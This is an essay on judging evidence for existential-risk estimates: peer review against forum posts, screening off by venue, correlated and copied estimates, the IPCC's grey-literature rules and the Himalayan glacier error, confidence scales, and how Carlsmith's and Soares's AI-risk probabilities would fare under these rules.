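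John's comparison is uneven because it compares a few hand-picked authors with the median journal article. He agrees with Thorstad that journal articles are usually better than forum posts. He also thinks more peer-reviewed work on AI would be valuable, though he would probably prefer more reports with published expert reviews. They still disagree, mostly about whether readers can pick out good authors without a journal's help. Readers can do this when authors have track records on similar questions, but nobody has a track record on extinction, so readers may end up choosing authors who are famous or who agree with them.

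Futerman, the principal author of the Statement on Pluralism, wants researchers to decide deliberately what each publication channel is for. He thinks peer review could give the field firmer methods and counteract the Matthew effect, in which people who are already well known get most of the attention. He cites Heesen and Bright on this effect, although they would abolish review before publication. But he accepts that AI safety became influential without much peer review, and he leaves open whether the field needs its own journal or a forum like the Alignment Forum. The signatories had no common view on this. Among them, Thorstad has defended peer review and Erica Thompson has criticised it.

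One critic found it contradictory to ask for both more attention to peer review and more respect for people without credentials. Futerman replied that the two may have different roles. This seems right, since a hospital technician can describe a possible failure on a forum and an engineer can later check it for a journal. However, Futerman doesn't say what the roles are, so his position doesn't yet help a reader decide how much weight to give a probability found on a forum.

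### Does the venue matter after a check?

One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second no longer affects the probability of the hypothesis. Let S mean that a paper is sound, let R be everything a reader learns by checking its data and reasoning, and let V be the venue, meaning the place where it appeared. The venue is screened off if

P(S | R, V) = P(S | R).

For example, someone who has multiplied Carlsmith's six probabilities herself knows the product is about 5% and would learn nothing more about the multiplication from hearing that a journal had accepted it.

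Most checks are less complete than this. In the earlier example, a journal's acceptance raises a reader's estimate that a paper is sound from 50% to 80%. Suppose she checks one paper from that journal and one unreviewed paper, and finds no serious errors in either. If she would notice nine in ten such errors, the odds that each paper is sound rise tenfold, which brings her estimate to 91% for the unreviewed paper and 98% for the journal paper. Her check reduces the difference made by the venue from 30 percentage points to 7.

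Even the 7 points depend on the journal's reviewers catching errors she misses. If she misses only errors hidden in the raw data, and the reviewers didn't look at the raw data either, she should give both papers 91%.

Thorstad answers that very few readers can verify a specialised article, and the rest need some assurance that somebody has. This is a good reason for most people to pay attention to the venue most of the time. Even specialists need that assurance for the parts of an argument outside their field, and almost any estimate of extinction risk has such parts.

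But publication in a journal isn't equally good evidence for every part of a paper. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk from research on dangerous pathogens, reviewers could check the accident figures against their sources and verify the arithmetic, but not the assumption that one pandemic in ten thousand would end in an existential catastrophe, because nobody has evidence on that. A reader with no training in biology can reasonably trust the figures and arithmetic somewhat more because a journal published them, but the assumption hardly any more, although the final estimate depends on both.

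Readers can also benefit from someone else's check, provided they can see it. If a commenter reworks a calculation under a forum post and shows each step, others can rely on the comment whatever kind of site it is on. The same reasoning favours publishing reviews, which lets readers see what the reviewers looked at and what they ignored. Thorstad's concern about softened criticism applies to signed reviews, so the reviews could be published without names and an independent editor could reject the work. Some journals already come close to this, including the one that published the reviews of Buhnerkempe and colleagues' ferret study.

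### One estimate in ten documents

A reader may find the same 2% estimate of extinction risk from engineered pandemics in several places, but it comes from the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. Citing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's journal article for the number makes a conference poll look like a peer-reviewed finding. The article's referees could confirm that the survey contained the number, but not that its participants knew anything about the risk. Later citations can easily omit the article's warning that nobody had calibrated the participants.

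Counting copies as independent sources can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose one document that reports a high risk doubles the odds that the risk really is high. Ten such documents, written independently, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ten together would only double the odds.

Most cases are somewhere in between. If the errors of *n* estimates are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as the average of

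n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For ten estimates, this comes to 5.3 when the correlation is 0.1, 1.8 when it is 0.5, and 1.1 when it is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million estimates would be worth no more than two independent ones.

The correlation is hard to measure because people can repeat an estimate without citing it. Many experts on existential risk have read Ord's book, and at least one expert in the Persuasion Tournament used it to justify a forecast. The tournament's medians are therefore not fully independent of Ord's figures, even though the people and method were different. Organisers could help gauge this influence by asking participants which published estimates they had seen before answering.

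Explicit copies are easier to deal with because a reader can trace each number back to whoever first produced it and count the origins instead of the documents. A repetition still has some value if the person repeating the figure checked it and would have dropped it if it had been wrong.

### How the IPCC handles grey literature

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to deal with repeated and unreviewed claims on a very large scale. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Its more than a thousand volunteer scientists review existing studies instead of doing new ones. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change, and Working Group III ways of limiting it.

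The IPCC can't rely on journals alone. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body the world's science academies created, cites an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references, 59% of Working Group II's and 36% of Working Group III's. Much of what is known about farming or energy costs comes from development agencies, farmers' cooperatives, companies and the International Energy Agency.

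The procedures posted by IPCC (2018), with amendments up to 2013, include an annex of rules for choosing sources. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may use reports from governments, companies, research institutes and other organisations, but must assess the quality and validity of each source before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social networks, broadcasts and personal communications of results are not acceptable.

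Authors who use a document that isn't publicly available must supply a copy. Reviewers can ask for it, and the panel's secretariat stores it after the review in case somebody reports an error. Under this rule, Pisani's missing working paper on the Great Filter would still be in an archive, and people could check its calculation.

In work on existential risk, the rules would exclude David Manheim's unpublished interviews with disease specialists, which is reasonable because nobody else can examine them. Oddly, they would also admit METR's report on the time horizons of AI models but exclude the LessWrong posts that point out weaknesses in its data. An author who followed the rules could cite the measurement but not some of the best criticism of it, unless the critics republished it elsewhere. The ban on blogs keeps out many worthless claims, but it would make more sense to exclude blogs only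 as evidence for a result and let authors cite them for objections that readers can verify.

### The Himalayan glaciers

Working Group II's 2007 report gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by projecting that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The cited source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. The climate science website Skeptical Science quotes the journalist Fred Pearce, who noted that somebody had extended the original claim to all Himalayan glaciers.

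The IPCC keeps its reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so the InterAcademy Council could find out what had gone wrong. Six experts reviewed the first draft of the section and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz noticed the contradiction about the area of ice. Hayley Fowler doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram range and named studies suggesting that they were growing. The authors left the text as it was, noting that they had failed to clarify the first point and had been "unable to get hold of the suggested references" for the second.

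India's government objected to the claim in the draft of the summary for policymakers, calling it a drastic conclusion that needed a reference or should be deleted. The authors removed the boxes from the summary and reworded its statements. Governments have to approve the summary line by line, but not the chapters, and the claim about 2035 stayed in the chapter on Asia.

In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the paragraph contained poorly substantiated estimates and had been drafted without properly applying the panel's standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). It noted that the paragraph was one of many in a 938-page volume and stood by its broader conclusion that the loss of glacier ice would accelerate.

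The case supports Thorstad's emphasis on reviewers who can reject a claim more than it supports a ban on unreviewed sources. The rules in 2007 already required authors to assess every unreviewed source, and a careful reader could have found the contradiction without knowing where the claim came from. Reviewers did find it, but they had no power to make the authors change the text, and the review editors, whose job was to see that authors dealt with such comments, didn't insist.

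The large number of comments made the mistake easier to miss. The chapter on Asia received 1,553 comments over the two drafts, and the whole Working Group II report received more than 37,000. The InterAcademy Council recommended that review editors identify the most important issues so that authors could concentrate on them. It also observed that the review was not truly independent, because the scientists responsible for producing each report also chose its review editors.

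The InterAcademy Council did not want the IPCC to give up grey literature. Harold Shapiro, who chaired its review committee, told reporters that such material is often relevant and appropriate, but that the IPCC needed clearer rules and stricter enforcement, according to Scientific American. The council found that IPCC authors had seldom labelled unreviewed sources as the rules required, and recommended that they do so in future.

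In October 2010 the IPCC adopted decisions on grey literature, uncertainty and the correction of errors (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010*, 2010), and it later issued revised procedures (IPCC, 2011). IISD (2012) reports that *New Scientist* criticised the panel's decisions on non-peer-reviewed sources, and that the secretariat issued a statement to clarify them.

The amended annex doesn't require the label the council wanted. It puts all sources into a single reference section, so readers have to recognise for themselves which ones no journal has reviewed. This is a pity, because a label would be easy to add and would help readers who can't check a source.

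The panel also adopted a procedure for correcting published reports, but only for mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. It leaves new discoveries and differences of opinion to the next assessment. METR's curve-fitting mistake would qualify under such a rule, but Carlsmith's move from 5% to more than 10% would not, because he changed his mind without finding a factual error.

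### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's authors also have to tell readers how sure they are. For the 2007 assessment they could choose between three scales.

| Scale | What the authors judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level of understanding | How much evidence there is and how far experts agree | High agreement, limited evidence |
| Confidence | The chance that a finding is correct | High confidence: about 8 in 10 |
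| Likelihood | The probability of a well-defined outcome | Very likely: above 90% |

Working Group I mainly used likelihood, Working Group II mainly used confidence, and Working Group III used only the level of understanding. The InterAcademy Council thought the confidence scale added nothing to the likelihood scale. For example, with a pair of fair dice, it is enough to say that a double six is extremely unlikely, without adding that we have very high confidence in that.

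The council also objected to how Working Group II had used the confidence scale. The group expressed very high confidence that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions, but the rating was high because the statement was so vague that almost nothing could refute it. The group also expressed high confidence that adapting to rising seas could cost at least 5% to 10% of GDP. That rating hid how weak the evidence was, because the estimate was based on a small number of unpublished studies.

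The council recommended that all three groups describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and add a numerical probability only when the outcome was well defined and there was enough evidence. For its next assessment, the IPCC stopped defining confidence as a chance of being right and made it a qualitative judgement based on evidence and agreement.

Separating the two kinds of judgement is particularly useful for existential risk, where similar probabilities can rest on very different evidence. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.0043% from non-human causes and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. They could use astronomers' counts of asteroids for the first estimate but had very little data for the second.

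The words on the likelihood scale are less useful for this subject because the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would include the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from both AI (0.38%) and natural pathogens (0.0018%), although the first is about 200 times the second. Anyone who adopted the IPCC's approach for existential risk would have to keep the numerical estimates.

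### Rules for evidence about AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with more than a hundred other experts, is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. It is part of a series on general-purpose AI that governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

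Unlike the IPCC, whose member governments negotiate the wording of its summaries, the AI experts can describe a danger without persuading every government to accept the sentence. On the other hand, a government can more easily ignore a text it has not approved, and nobody outside the group has the power that India's government used over the draft summary on glaciers.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same country or with the same affiliation. These rules should make it harder for one company or research community to control the panel's conclusions, but they don't help members decide whether a company's system card or a preprint is good enough to cite.

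Deciding which sources to accept is harder for AI than for climate science, because developers have much of the evidence and publish it themselves. The IPCC's rules allow industry reports, so a panel that copied them could cite a developer's account of its own model if the panel assessed the account's quality. But it could not cite a blog post by an outside researcher who had found a fault in the developer's tests.

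The systematic review of AI threat models by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute selects sources mainly by content. A document qualifies if it proposes or substantially develops either an account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including the causal steps, or a way of classifying such accounts. The team excludes work on bias, privacy or misinformation that has no connection to an existential outcome, work on safety measures that takes the threat for granted, and documents that only cite other people's threat models.

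The last exclusion is a simple way to prevent double counting. If ten blog posts repeat one scenario without adding to it, only the original qualifies. A review of probability estimates could use the same rule and admit a document only if its author produced a new estimate or a new argument for an old one. The team has to read each document to apply the rule, which takes much longer than sorting by journal. It asks experts to include doubtful cases when they suggest documents, and screens these itself against criteria it registered in advance.

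### A report and a forum post

Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 5%, and Soares put it at more than 77%. Their estimates are a convenient test of these rules. Carlsmith published his in a report for Open Philanthropy. Soares gave his in a review of that report, which he also posted on LessWrong, lightly edited and with Carlsmith's replies.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors could cite Carlsmith's report after assessing its quality, but not Soares's forum post. They could perhaps cite a nearly identical version of the post in Open Philanthropy's collection of reviews, because an organisation published it. If so, the rule can't be measuring the quality of the text, since it accepts or rejects almost the same words depending on where they appear.

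By Thorstad's standard, the two texts are more equal. No reviewer could have blocked either text's publication, so neither has the kind of support he asks for. John would presumably prefer Carlsmith's report because it comes with published expert reviews, though one of them, by Soares, strongly disagrees with it.

Screeners have to read more to apply the criteria for the review of threat models. Carlsmith's report clearly qualifies, because he lays out the causal steps and argues for each. Soares's review is a borderline case because he borrows Carlsmith's steps. The screeners would have to decide whether his reasons for the much higher probabilities develop the threat model or only comment on it. His review more easily qualifies for a catalogue of estimates, since he produced his own numbers.

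A reader of both texts can check the multiplication and see where the two men disagree, but she can't check the probabilities, which are judgements about technology and politics over several decades. Learning that a journal had accepted one of the texts should hardly change her mind about which is closer to the truth.

She should count them as two people's opinions, but not as two independent analyses. If AI could cause a catastrophe by a route that Carlsmith's six steps leave out, neither estimate accounts for it. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% replaces his 5%, so a list that includes both figures counts his opinion twice.

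On the IPCC's likelihood scale, Carlsmith's first estimate would make the catastrophe "very unlikely" and Soares's would make it "likely". Because the evidence is limited and agreement is low, an assessment that followed the InterAcademy Council's advice would print neither number as a finding. But the IPCC also requires its lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with a consensus. There is no consensus here, and an assessment that followed both rules could report the two figures as the opinions of named individuals, along with Thorstad's 0.00002% for the same argument.
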